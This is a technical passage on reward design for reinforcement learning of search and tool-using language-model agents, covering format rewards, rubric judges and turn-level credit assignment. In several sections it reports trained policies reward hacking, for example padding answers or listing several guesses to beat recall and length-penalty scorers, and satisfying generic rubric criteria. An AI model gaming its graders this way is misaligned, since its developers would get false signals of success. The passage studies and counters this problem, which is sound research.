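A badly chosen rule can be easier to exploit than a model, despite the arguments above for rules. In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained search agents to fill in words removed from Wikipedia passages and then to answer questions. They compared three ways of scoring answers on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. In each case, half of the total reward was for correct format.

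The first reward was token recall alone, which, unlike F1, does not penalize extra words. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", an answer that names every town in Mississippi scores 1. The policy therefore learned to pad its answers with irrelevant material.

Wu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for length. With $|a|$ and $|g|$ for the lengths of the answer and the reference, the reward became

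$$\text{recall} - 0.2\,\min\!\Big(\max\!\Big(\log_2\frac{|a|}{8\,|g|},\,0\Big),\,4\Big)$$

Answers became much shorter, but the policy now listed several candidates in the space it had. This worked because the formula applies no penalty until an answer is more than eight times as long as the reference, so with a two-word reference the policy can offer eight two-word guesses without penalty. Each doubling after that lowers the reward by 0.2, up to a maximum of 0.8. A very long answer that contains the reference therefore still gets 0.2, which is more than a short wrong answer gets.

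The third option was a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which received the question, the reference and the policy's answer and returned 1 or 0. Its instructions include an example of a list that mixes right and wrong names, which the judge must mark incorrect. This closes the loophole that the length penalty had left open. The policy trained with the judge scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained with plain recall and 19.48 points higher than the one trained with recall and the length penalty. Wu and colleagues do not explicitly match these figures to the rewards, but the matching follows from their report that plain recall did worst.

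The margins probably overstate the judge's advantage, because a Qwen model of the same size also graded the test answers. A policy that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would have gained on the test too. The padding and the lists are still real failures, visible to anyone reading the answers. The comparison also leaves out exact match, the rule used in Search-R1, which gives 0 to a padded answer or a list. It shows that a judge can beat a weak rule, but not whether it would beat exact match.

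### Checking against a reference and scoring quality

The judge in *MASKSEARCH* is a neural network, but its task is narrower than that of DeepSeek's helpfulness model, since it only checks whether the policy's short answer means the same as the reference answer. It still gives an outcome reward and acts as a verifier that tolerates differences in wording. To exploit it, the policy has to get a wrong answer accepted as equivalent to the reference. A model that scores general quality doesn't compare the output with a reference, so the policy can exploit any feature that raises the score.

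| Scorer | What it compares the output with | What a successful hack must do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match or tests | A fixed string or set of tests | Pass the check with wrong work |
| Judge with a reference | A known correct answer | Make a wrong answer seem equivalent |
| Judge with a rubric | Written criteria | Seem to meet the criteria |
| Neural reward model | No explicit standard | Show features that raters tended to prefer |

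The choice therefore depends on the task as well as on the scorer. A question about a birthplace needs at most a model judge that compares the answer with a reference answer. A request to survey the treatments for a disease has many acceptable answers and no single reference, and rubrics have become a common way to score such work.

### Rubrics for research agents

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open model of 8 billion parameters to search the web and scientific papers and write long answers with citations. For each question, a rubric lists criteria with weights $w_k$. GPT-4.1-mini acts as the judge and gives each criterion a mark $j_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The score is

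$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, j_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

In an invented example, naming the approved drug has weight 2, citing a trial has weight 1, and copying passages word for word has weight −1. An answer that names the drug, half-meets the requirement to cite a trial, and copies passages word for word scores (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3, or 0.5. Without the copying, it would score 0.83.

A language model asked to write such criteria from memory may miss recent evidence, so Shao and colleagues first search the web for each question and give the results to the model that writes the rubric. During training, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's latest attempts and adds criteria. Some reward useful findings that the existing rubric lacks, and others penalise new tricks, such as copying retrieved text to improve the citation score. The software drops any added criterion on which every attempt gets the same mark,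 because it no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. Of the rest, it keeps those whose marks vary most. Separate rewards cover format, searching and citations.

This brings back much of what DeepSeek wanted to avoid, because the criteria change along with the policy and another model has to run throughout training to update them. Rewriting a list of criteria is still simpler than retraining a network. The whole reinforcement learning run took 27,000 GPU hours, compared with 136 for the earlier stage of training on demonstrations.

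On four benchmarks of long answers, the model averaged 53.9 after training on the demonstrations and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. The gains ranged from 6.4 to 16.0 points. OpenAI's Deep Research product averaged 64.9 on the same benchmarks, though partly on samples of 100 questions. Search-R1 at 7 billion parameters averaged 14.9. It had trained on short factual answers and doesn't produce citations, so its score mostly shows how little that training prepares a model to write reports. The benchmarks also use rubrics, but people wrote or checked those rubrics, so the benchmarks are a more independent test than the training reward.

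### Rubric judges and the same curve

Explicit criteria do not prevent over-optimisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with fixed rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on different questions and graded its responses with both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These were single responses, not agent rollouts.

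For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The stronger judge is also imperfect, but a constant bias would not make its scores fall during training. Yang and colleagues also found that the policy's responses had become more uniform and template-like, which is consistent with the policy having learned to satisfy generic criteria such as "well-organized".

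*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter reference, counting a criterion as met only if three leading models from different companies all agree. Each model scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders, which is within the range that human graders reach with each other. Because the panel applies the same rubric as the training judge, it can reveal criteria that the judge wrongly marked as met, but not anything the rubric left out. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants known biases in a judge, so that researchers know which exploit to look for during training.

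As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that the policy can't count on any one criterion. The same remaining criteria apply to all attempts at a question, which keeps their scores comparable for GRPO. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so a second version of the method removes similar criteria together.

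With about half the criteria left out at each step, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 30.1% on medical questions between steps 400 and 600, compared with 28.2% in the ordinary run, and 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4%, as graded by the stronger judge. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points in the ordinary run. The ordinary runs peaked at 31.2% on medical questions and 67.5% on science questions, so a developer who can afford to use the stronger judge every 20 steps, at about 20 times the price per token, would have got higher scores by keeping the best version from the ordinary run.

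## Whether to reward correct format

An agent's tool calls must follow a fixed syntax so that a program can find them in the text. If a model in Search-R1 writes "I should look up the perfume" as ordinary prose, or misspells the query tag, no search happens and the model has to answer from memory.

An outcome reward favours correct syntax indirectly, since rollouts with working calls succeed more often. A designer can also add a format reward, which is given for using the required tags or call syntax whether or not the answer is right. Search-R1 left out a format reward because its trained model already followed the required format. DeepSeek-R1 used one alongside its accuracy reward.

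### The four-case reward

Jin also led a later study that tested the choice directly. In it, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, added a format reward with weight $\lambda$ to the Search-R1 recipe:

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{right answer, correct format}\\ 1-\lambda & \text{right answer, wrong format}\\ \lambda & \text{wrong answer, correct format}\\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, wrong format}\end{cases}$$

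The reward is a weighted sum, $(1-\lambda)c + \lambda f$, where $c$ is 1 for a right answer, $f$ is 1 for correct format, and each is 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a right answer adds 0.8 and correct format adds 0.2, so the four possible rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

The format check is stricter than the software that runs the searches. It requires reasoning before every search and before the answer, and it allows no text outside the tags. A rollout can complete all its searches, answer correctly and still fail because of a stray sentence between two tags. The check also passes a rollout that reasons and answers without searching, so the format reward can teach a model to write search calls properly but doesn't encourage it to search.

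### Results by model

Jin and colleagues trained base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 on the same questions as Search-R1 and tested them on the same seven question sets. They set $\lambda$ to 0.2 for the models with 3 and 14 billion parameters and to 0.4 for those with 7 billion. The average exact-match scores were as follows.

| Model | PPO, outcome only | PPO, with format | GRPO, outcome only | GRPO, with format |
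|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, base | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.312 | 0.382 |
| 3 billion, instruct | 0.325 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7 billion, base | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.350 | 0.420 |
| 7 billion, instruct | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 14 billion, base | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.462 | 0.491 |
| 14 billion, instruct | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

Jin and colleagues write that the format reward "consistently improves" final performance, particularly for base models. In their table, scores rise in 8 of the 12 pairs and fall in 4. The average change is +0.040 for base models and +0.001 for instruct models. Three base-model runs gained 0.070 to 0.086, and the other nine changes are smaller than 0.03. Those nine could be noise, because the table gives only one score per setting and no margin of error.

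The comparison also slightly favours the format reward. Jin and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ and kept the best for each model size, while the outcome-only runs had no equivalent setting. The outcome-only PPO averages are identical to those in Search-R1, which trained for 500 steps, whereas runs in the later study could last up to 600. Neither difference is likely to explain a gain of 0.086, but together they could explain some of the smaller gains.

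The gain for the smallest base model came mostly from questions that need several searches. With PPO, its average rose from 0.174 to 0.308 on the four multi-step sets, but only from 0.476 to 0.498 on the three sets of simpler questions. On Bamboogle, it scored 0.323, compared with 0.088 after Search-R1 training, so the lower score was not a fixed limit of a model that size.

### Why base models gain most

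A base model has had little training in following instructions, so at first it often ignores the prompt's rules about tags. Suppose it writes valid calls in 10% of rollouts, and 30% of those lead to a right answer, while rollouts without valid calls always fail. Only 3% of rollouts then earn an outcome reward. In a group of five, the size Jin and colleagues used for GRPO, the chance of at least one success is 14%. The chance of at least one well-formed rollout is 41%, so a format reward provides a learning signal in about three times as many groups. It would help much less with an instruct model that writes mostly valid calls from the start.

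A format reward doesn't help much if the model rarely calls the search engine. Jin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It was slow to start searching, which they attribute to weak instruction following. It averaged 0.344 with PPO and 0.100 with GRPO, where training collapsed. The base model of the same size scored 0.434 with PPO and 0.420 with GRPO. These base model scores match the runs with the format reward, so the reasoning model was probably trained with that reward too.

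*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a format reward helps instruct models as well. With the same four-case reward and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did better across the paper's benchmarks than they did without the format reward, and their responses stayed much shorter. During training, however, these models write their own search results from memory. They have to produce the whole structure, including those results, in one uninterrupted response, so they have more chances to make format errors than a model using a real search engine.

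### How a large weight goes wrong

If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, a wrong answer in the correct format earns more than a right answer in the wrong format. At 0.8, the largest value Jin and colleagues tried, the rewards for these two cases are 0.8 and 0.2, so a policy can average a reward of 0.8 without answering any question correctly.

A large weight on format can also discourage searching, because each extra call could break the format. In an invented example, a policy that answers at once always uses the correct format and is right 20% of the time. If it searches first, it is right 40% of the time but uses the correct format in only 80% of rollouts. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the average reward is 0.36 for answering at once and 0.48 for searching. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the averages are 0.68 and 0.64, so training favours answering at once.

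Jin and colleagues studied the format reward's weight, $\lambda$, most closely on the 7-billion-parameter base model with PPO. They found that a small $\lambda$ had little effect and a very large one lowered final performance, which they suggest was due to overfitting to the format reward. Larger values also made the training reward converge faster, partly because the training reward includes the format reward and format is easier to learn than answering. With the best weight they found, this model's average score was only 0.003 higher than with the outcome reward alone.

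With GRPO, reducing $\lambda$ gives only partial protection, because it does not weaken the training for format on questions the model never gets right. Suppose four attempts at a question are all wrong, but two are correctly formatted. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A $\lambda$ of 0.01 produces the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

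### Making format a condition

Some designers make correct format a condition of earning any reward for the answer. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper on search agents, multiplies the answer's F1 score by a format reward of 0 or 1. *BAPO* (2026) gives the F1 score if the format is right and −1 if it is wrong. The table below applies these rules to an invented group of four rollouts, with an F1 of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Each cell gives the reward, with the GRPO advantage in parentheses.

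| Rollout | Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.2$ | F1 times format | −1 for wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, correct format | 1 (+1.21) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.51) |
| Right answer, wrong format | 0.8 (+0.73) | 0 (−0.58) | −1 (−0.90) |
| Wrong answer, correct format | 0.2 (−0.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (+0.30) |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0 (−1.21) | 0 (−0.58) | −1 (−0.90) |

Both conditional rules discourage a right answer with a formatting slip, which is a problem if the check is as strict as the one described above. The multiplied version also gives no signal when every answer in the group is wrong, so it can't help a weak base model early in training. The −1 rule can, but in this group it makes a well-formed wrong answer more likely. Once the policy always gets the format right, all three rules rank rollouts only by their answers.

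*Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives small language models a reward of 0 for tool calls that are not valid JSON, a standard notation for structured data. It also includes a separate reward for valid JSON, which shrinks to a minor component once the model writes valid JSON reliably.

### Partial credit for tool names and arguments

A search query has one free-text field, but many tools need a name and several named arguments. A call can have perfect syntax and still name the wrong tool. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained models on 4,000 examples of general tool use that come with the correct call for each step. Their format reward is 0 or 1. To this they add a correctness reward,

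$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\,\frac{S}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

where $S$ adds up the overlap in tool names, the overlap in argument names and the number of correct argument values, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible total. Suppose the correct call books a hotel with the city set to Rome and the stay set to two nights. The maximum is 1 for the tool, 1 for the argument names and 2 for the values. A call that is right except for asking for three nights scores 3 out of 4, which gives a correctness reward of 1.5 and a total of 2.5. A well-formed call to an unrelated tool gets −3 for correctness and −2 in total.

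Qian and colleagues then removed the partial credit in stages and measured overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark. All three models were instruct versions trained with GRPO.

| Model | Partial credit | Exact names required | Exact arguments required | Whole answer exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46.20% | 40.71% | 37.65% | 36.72% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 52.98% | 52.06% | 51.36% | 51.40% |
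| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.10% | 39.82% | 38.62% | 35.95% |

Partial credit did best for every model, though for different reasons. Under the strictest rule, the smallest Qwen model wrote calls almost as well as before in one main category (76.44%, against 77.96%), but its success at recognising when no available tool fitted the request fell from 56.44% to 12.24%. The Llama model could still recognise such requests, but its score for writing calls in the same category fell from 74.38% to 52.00%.

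Qian and colleagues also varied the weight on format. In their original design, format accounts for one seventh of the total reward range. Raising its share to a third, by shrinking the correctness range, lowered accuracy for all three models, from 46.20% to 39.47% for the smallest. They conclude that correctness should carry more weight. But another version, which started with equal ranges for format and correctness and gradually reduced format's share to a quarter, did better than the original on two of the three models, even though it gave format more weight throughout. An abrupt switch after 30 steps did worse than the original on all three. No run left out the format reward, so we can't tell from these experiments whether it is needed.

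Later papers have reused this reward, including *GDPO* (2026) and *SAW* (2026), which both study how to combine several rewards in training. Others still use all-or-nothing scoring. A baseline in *SpaceTools* (2025) gives a reward of 1 only if the format, tool name and arguments all match. *MATCH* (2026) describes Tool-Zero, a method that falls between the two and changes how strict the scoring is as training proceeds.

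### Teaching the format before or during training

A supervised warm-up teaches the model the syntax before reinforcement learning by training it to copy demonstrations. Qian and colleagues tested a 400-example warm-up on four instruct models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO did worse with the warm-up than without it in all 12 comparisons across three benchmarks. The largest Qwen model reached 39.25% on the function-calling benchmark with the warm-up and 58.38% without it. It recognised irrelevant tools only 14.19% of the time with the warm-up, against 76.68% without it, so it had apparently learned to call a tool regardless of the request. With PPO, the warm-up helped in 8 of the 12 comparisons.

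Qian and colleagues suspect that the warm-up made models memorise its examples. Every run also had a format reward, so the result shows that this warm-up didn't help under GRPO when added to a format reward, but not how well a warm-up would work in place of one. Developers often use both a warm-up and a format reward. *ToolVision* (2026), on tools for analysing images, starts with 4,057 supervised examples and still gives format a weight of 0.2 in reinforcement learning. *Learning to Explore* (2026) uses supervised steps followed by a format reward with a weight of 0.5. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026), which trains search agents in the same two stages, includes format penalties in its main baseline.

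Ye and colleagues avoid the warm-up by putting three worked examples in the prompt, then two, then none. When they added a stage with one example, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the TriviaQA question set fell from 75.4% to 20.8%, and the model tended to stop searching early. With the shorter schedule, their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 40.16%, against 37.26% for a method with a supervised warm-up, though it scored higher on only three of the five question sets.

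Ye and colleagues also tried a stronger starting model, Qwen3-8B, on two mathematics contests where it could run Python code. It scored 64.1% and 51.7%, against 67.0% and 49.3% for a method that begins with supervised training. Each contest has 30 problems, so each gap is less than one problem. In the search experiments, the reward is 80% accuracy and 20% format, and they did not test worked examples without the format part. Worked examples may therefore replace a supervised warm-up, but this evidence doesn't show that they replace a format reward, even for a stronger model.

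Constrained decoding enforces the syntax of a tool call while the model writes it. At each step, the software assigns zero probability to every token that would break the call's grammar and rescales the remaining probabilities. This guarantees that any call the model starts will parse, but the model still has to decide when to call a tool and what to put in the arguments.

Constraining the model's output to a grammar also complicates training. If the grammar allows only one token, the rescaled probability of that token is 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so its policy gradient is zero. The model never learns to write that token unaided and will need the same constraint after training. If the optimiser uses the original probabilities instead, it credits the model for tokens that the software chose.

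## Spreading one final reward over many tool calls

GRPO gives every token the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore makes a useful search less likely if the rollout later fails, and pointless searches more likely if it succeeds.

PPO can assign different credit to different turns if its value network makes good predictions. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent for terminal tasks, depends entirely on those predictions because it samples only one rollout per task and so has no group to compare it with. Its reward, given at the last token, is the number of test assertions that the final state satisfies.

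### Why uniform credit works on average

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of success after the model takes action $a$ in context $s$, and let $V(s)$ be its average chance of success from that context. For a final reward $R$ and a baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the action,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-V(s))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

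The reward that follows a given action in a given context averages $Q(s,a)$, so $Q$ can replace $R$. The gradient term averages zero over the possible actions, so subtracting $V(s)$ instead of $b$ doesn't change the average update. On average, the update favours actions that raise the chance of success, even though each reward also reflects everything else in the rollout. This holds only approximately for GRPO, because the mean and standard deviation it uses include the reward of the rollout being scored.

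When the group of attempts is small, the update to a tool call can easily go in the wrong direction. Suppose that five of eight attempts open with a useful search and three of those succeed, while one of the other three attempts succeeds. Half the group succeeded, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Three attempts then raise the probability of the useful search and two lower it. If one of the successes with the search had failed and one of the failures without it had succeeded, two attempts would have raised its probability and three would have lowered it.

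If half of $N$ attempts include a certain call, and the success rate is near 50%, the difference in success rate between the two halves has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt N$. For a true difference $\delta$ to be twice that error, $N$ must be about $4/\delta^2$. Detecting the effect of a call that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points therefore takes about 100 attempts, and detecting a 2-point effect takes about 10,000. If the same total influence is spread evenly over ten times as many calls, each call needs a hundred times as many attempts. These attempts needn't all be at one question, because training can pool evidence from similar tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, similarly describes a final reward that becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

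### Groups without contrast

GRPO learns nothing from the reward when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^n+(1-p)^n$$

| Chance of success per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
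| 50% | 0.008 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The values for 99%, 95% and 80% are the same as those for 1%, 5% and 20%. Larger groups help, but at a success rate of 1%, even in a group of 64, all attempts get the same reward about half the time.

Long tasks make such groups more common. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time but cannot recover from a mistake, it succeeds in 12% of attempts, and 13% of groups of 16 have no contrast. At 40 steps, it succeeds in 1.5% of attempts, and 79% of groups have no contrast. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so these figures overstate the problem, but a model that learns well on short tasks may still get almost no signal on long ones.

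### Choosing tasks and dropping groups

A developer can choose tasks that the model solves about half the time. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several mixes of difficulty on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent queries a travel database and writes an itinerary that must meet a budget and other constraints. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on sets of 1,000 tasks. The success rate was 25.9% after training on hard tasks alone, 45.3% after easy tasks, 41.1% after medium tasks and 49.9% after a mixture. They think hard tasks gave a poor result because successful attempts were rare. The reward gave partial credit early in training, which should have reduced this problem.

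However, success rates change during training, so a selection of tasks made before training goes out of date. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that only around 20% of tasks gave any contrast, even though they had already filtered their training data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on single-turn tool calls and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on multi-turn ones.

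They also found that if all attempts at a task succeed in one pass through the data, they usually all succeed in the next. For most of training, the chance of this was above 80% in the single-turn setting and above 90% in the multi-turn one. Their software therefore skips such tasks before generating any rollouts. It also trains on only some of the rollouts it does generate, choosing a subset whose rewards vary most. With right-or-wrong rewards, that means equal numbers of successes and failures where possible. Training on fewer rollouts saves a lot of time because, in their setting, updating the model took three to five times as much computation as generating rollouts.

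With both changes, training reached comparable accuracy 1.7 times as fast in the single-turn setting and 2.6 times as fast in the multi-turn setting. Liu and colleagues don't give separate speed-ups for each change, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from skipping tasks. The filter also keeps every task that the model always fails. In the multi-turn setting, training improved accuracy only modestly. A better system prompt raised the untrained model from 22.7% to 37.2% on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, and training raised it to 39.4%.

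Another remedy, dynamic sampling, generates more groups than the update needs and discards those whose rollouts all earned the same reward. The discarded rollouts still use compute, and Liu and colleagues report that dynamic sampling lengthened training considerably. Wu and colleagues found a smaller increase. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses dynamic sampling, took about 5% to 12% more GPU hours than GRPO. It raised TravelPlanner success from 30.1% to 36.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 48.2% to 45.6% at 3 billion and from 62.8% to 58.4% at 7 billion. Larger models succeed more often, so they probably have fewer same-reward groups to replace.

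### A reward for retrieving the answer

A designer can reward progress within a failed attempt instead of changing the tasks. Jin and colleagues tried this in their May 2025 study of search agents. They kept the four-case reward for answers and format, except that a rollout with a wrong answer and correct format earned an extra $\lambda_r = 0.1$ if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the passages it had retrieved.

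The average exact-match scores on seven question sets, all for Qwen2.5 base models, were as follows.

| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Only the first change is large, and each setting has only one score. Still, the retrieval reward, which was meant to improve searching, produced no clear gain in any setting, and for the 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, larger values of $\lambda_r$ made the results steadily worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model already learns to write good queries from the outcome reward, because retrieving the right passage usually leads to the right answer. They add that the retrieval reward may restrict the model to a narrower search path than it would otherwise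 learn.

The check they used was also crude. In the perfume question, the passage that names Britney Spears is essential, but it doesn't contain "McComb", so an attempt that finds it and stops there gets no extra reward. On a yes-or-no question, a substring test for "no" can succeed on any passage that contains "known". The questions all had short answers, and the test would make little sense for a report or a code change.

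The retrieval reward also did not fix uniform credit, because it was added to the score for the whole rollout. Suppose a group has four wrong answers in the correct format, two of which followed a search that retrieved the right answer. If the format earns 0.2 and the retrieval 0.1, the rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the GRPO advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The rewards now differ within the group, but the update reinforces the wrong final answers in the first two rollouts as strongly as the successful searches. *ProCredit* (2026) runs a task's acceptance checks on intermediate states and credits each change in progress to the turn that caused it. This helped, while adding the same progress to the rollout's total score did not, which suggests that assigning credit to individual turns is what matters.

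### Comparing actions from the same state

People can label each step by hand, but that is expensive. *The Horizon Gap* cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which a reward model for mathematics trained on step labels beat one trained on final answers, but required 800,000 human labels. Most recent methods for agents try to estimate step-level credit from data that training already produces.

Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), which Feng, Xue and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the fact that several attempts at one task may pass through the same state. It compares what followed from the different actions they took there. In outline, the advantage of an action at step $t$ of rollout $i$ is

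$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\omega\,\frac{R_{i,t}-\mathrm{mean}_s(R)}{\mathrm{std}_s(R)}$$

where $A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage, $R_{i,t}$ is the reward the rollout goes on to collect, discounted for delay, and $\omega$ is a weight. The mean and standard deviation cover all the actions that the group took from state $s$.

In an invented text game, four of eight attempts succeed, so GRPO gives the successes an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. Five attempts reach the same locked door. Four use the key and win, while the fifth walks away and loses. Ignoring the discount, rewards from that state have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the method adds 0.5 to the advantage for using the key and subtracts 2 from the advantage for walking away. This penalizes the mistake most heavily and requires no value network or additional rollouts.

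The comparison needs states that recur. A room in a game or a page in an online shop can recur exactly, but two search agents that word their queries differently will get different passages and may never share a state after the question. If only one rollout visits a state, the second term is zero and the method reduces to GRPO. This may explain why GiGPO scored below GRPO when Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on long searches in *TRACE*. Across four benchmarks, GiGPO averaged 26.5% with the smaller model and 29.7% with the larger, compared with 29.5% and 32.5% for GRPO. These were single runs by researchers promoting their own method.

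### Crediting only the turns that fed the answer

Xie, Zheng and colleagues use the agent's memory to decide which turns to credit. Their method, ECHO, shares its name with unrelated terminal-agent work by Shrivastava and colleagues. After each tool call, the model writes a short finding, and the software stores it with its turn number. When the context fills up, the model chooses up to eight past findings to keep. The software builds a new context from those findings and the three latest turns, and the search continues.

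The list of kept findings also records which earlier turns the final answer could have drawn on. Let $\mu_{i,t}$ be 1 if a token belongs to one of four kinds of text, and 0 otherwise: the text after the last rebuilding of the context, a turn whose finding was in that last context, the finding itself, or a choice of which findings to keep. The token's advantage is then

$$\tilde A_{i,t}=\mu_{i,t}\,\max(A_i,0)$$

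A wasted search in a successful attempt gets no credit unless the model keeps its finding. The maximum sets every negative advantage to zero, so a useful search in a failed attempt gets no blame. Xie and colleagues argue that a failed attempt doesn't reveal whether the findings it kept were irrelevant, misleading or misused. But this means failures never directly make a bad action less likely. The rule also credits whatever the model kept, whether or not it contributed to the answer, and gives no credit to an early search that led to a later one if the model dropped the early search's finding.

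On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 43.4% with this method and 28.9% with GRPO. Much of that gap may come from memory, because both had a working context of 32,000 tokens, but the new method could rebuild its context and so read up to 192,000 tokens per attempt. A better test of the credit rule keeps the memory and applies the advantage to all tokens as usual. That version averaged 35.6% across a range of other benchmarks, compared with 40.2% for the full method. The 4.6-point difference still combines the effects of selective credit and dropping negative advantages, because no run tested the first without the second.

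If a rollout is too short to fill its context, all of it counts as the final part and every token is eligible for credit. The perfume rollout would still get a uniform +1, including on its pointless third search.

### Measuring progress towards a known answer

The strongest comparison from 2026 between turn-level credit and an outcome-only reward on long tasks is in *TRACE*, whose search agents could make up to 60 tool calls. All the runs at each model size shared the same starting model, training data, tools and final reward. The method measures progress by asking how easy the reference answer has become to predict. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the average log-probability $\bar\ell_k$ of the reference answer's tokens, given everything in the rollout so far. With $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\varepsilon$ for the remaining gap and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the credit for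 the next call is

$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap receives a reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A call that leaves the gap unchanged receives 0, and one that widens it receives a negative reward.

Suppose $\bar\ell$ for "McComb, Mississippi" is −4 at the start of the perfume question, −3 after the passage that names Britney Spears, and −0.3 after the passage about her birthplace. The first search earns 0.28, the second earns 2.05, and a third that adds nothing earns 0. The credits add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so redundant calls can't increase the total.

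The first search looks undervalued here, since the second depended on it. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a weighted average of its own credit and the next two calls' credits, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This raises the first search's credit from 0.28 to 0.79, although the averaged credits no longer cancel out exactly over redundant calls. The last few turns also get a share of the final result. The software multiplies the total by 0.2 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

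| Model | Benchmark | GRPO | *TRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion | Average of four | 29.5% | 34.0% |
| 30 billion (about 3 billion active per token) | BrowseComp-Plus | 36.4% | 42.6% |
| 30 billion (about 3 billion active per token) | Average of four | 32.5% | 38.1% |

Tao and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that uniform credit punishes useful searches in failed attempts. But at the weight they use, the new term mostly softens that punishment, since halving the gap adds about 0.14 to an advantage that might be −1. The larger effect may be on groups in which every attempt fails. GRPO's own term is zero there, but the turn credit isn't normalised within the group, so these attempts still provide a signal. Training the model to predict tool outputs is another way to learn from them. The design also needs tuning. In trials with the smaller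 model, giving turn credit too much weight cut the score on BrowseComp-Plus from 35.6% to 31.1%, and looking too many calls ahead cut it to 28.9%, below plain GRPO. These trials were single runs, so small differences between settings mean little.

The method also needs a short reference answer. A code change could be written correctly in many different ways, so the probability of one particular patch would be a poor measure of progress.

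### When the extra signal pays

Turn-level credit is most justified when attempts involve dozens of calls, most attempts fail, and the designer has a reliable way to measure progress. On shorter tasks, a plain success reward can do nearly as well. In Wu and colleagues' TravelPlanner experiments, the demonstrations averaged about nine tool calls. At each model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, rewarding only complete success scored 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points below the best of four rewards. The alternatives gave partial credit for satisfying some of the constraints, but they applied it to the whole rollout, so the experiments test denser rewards rather than credit for individual turns.

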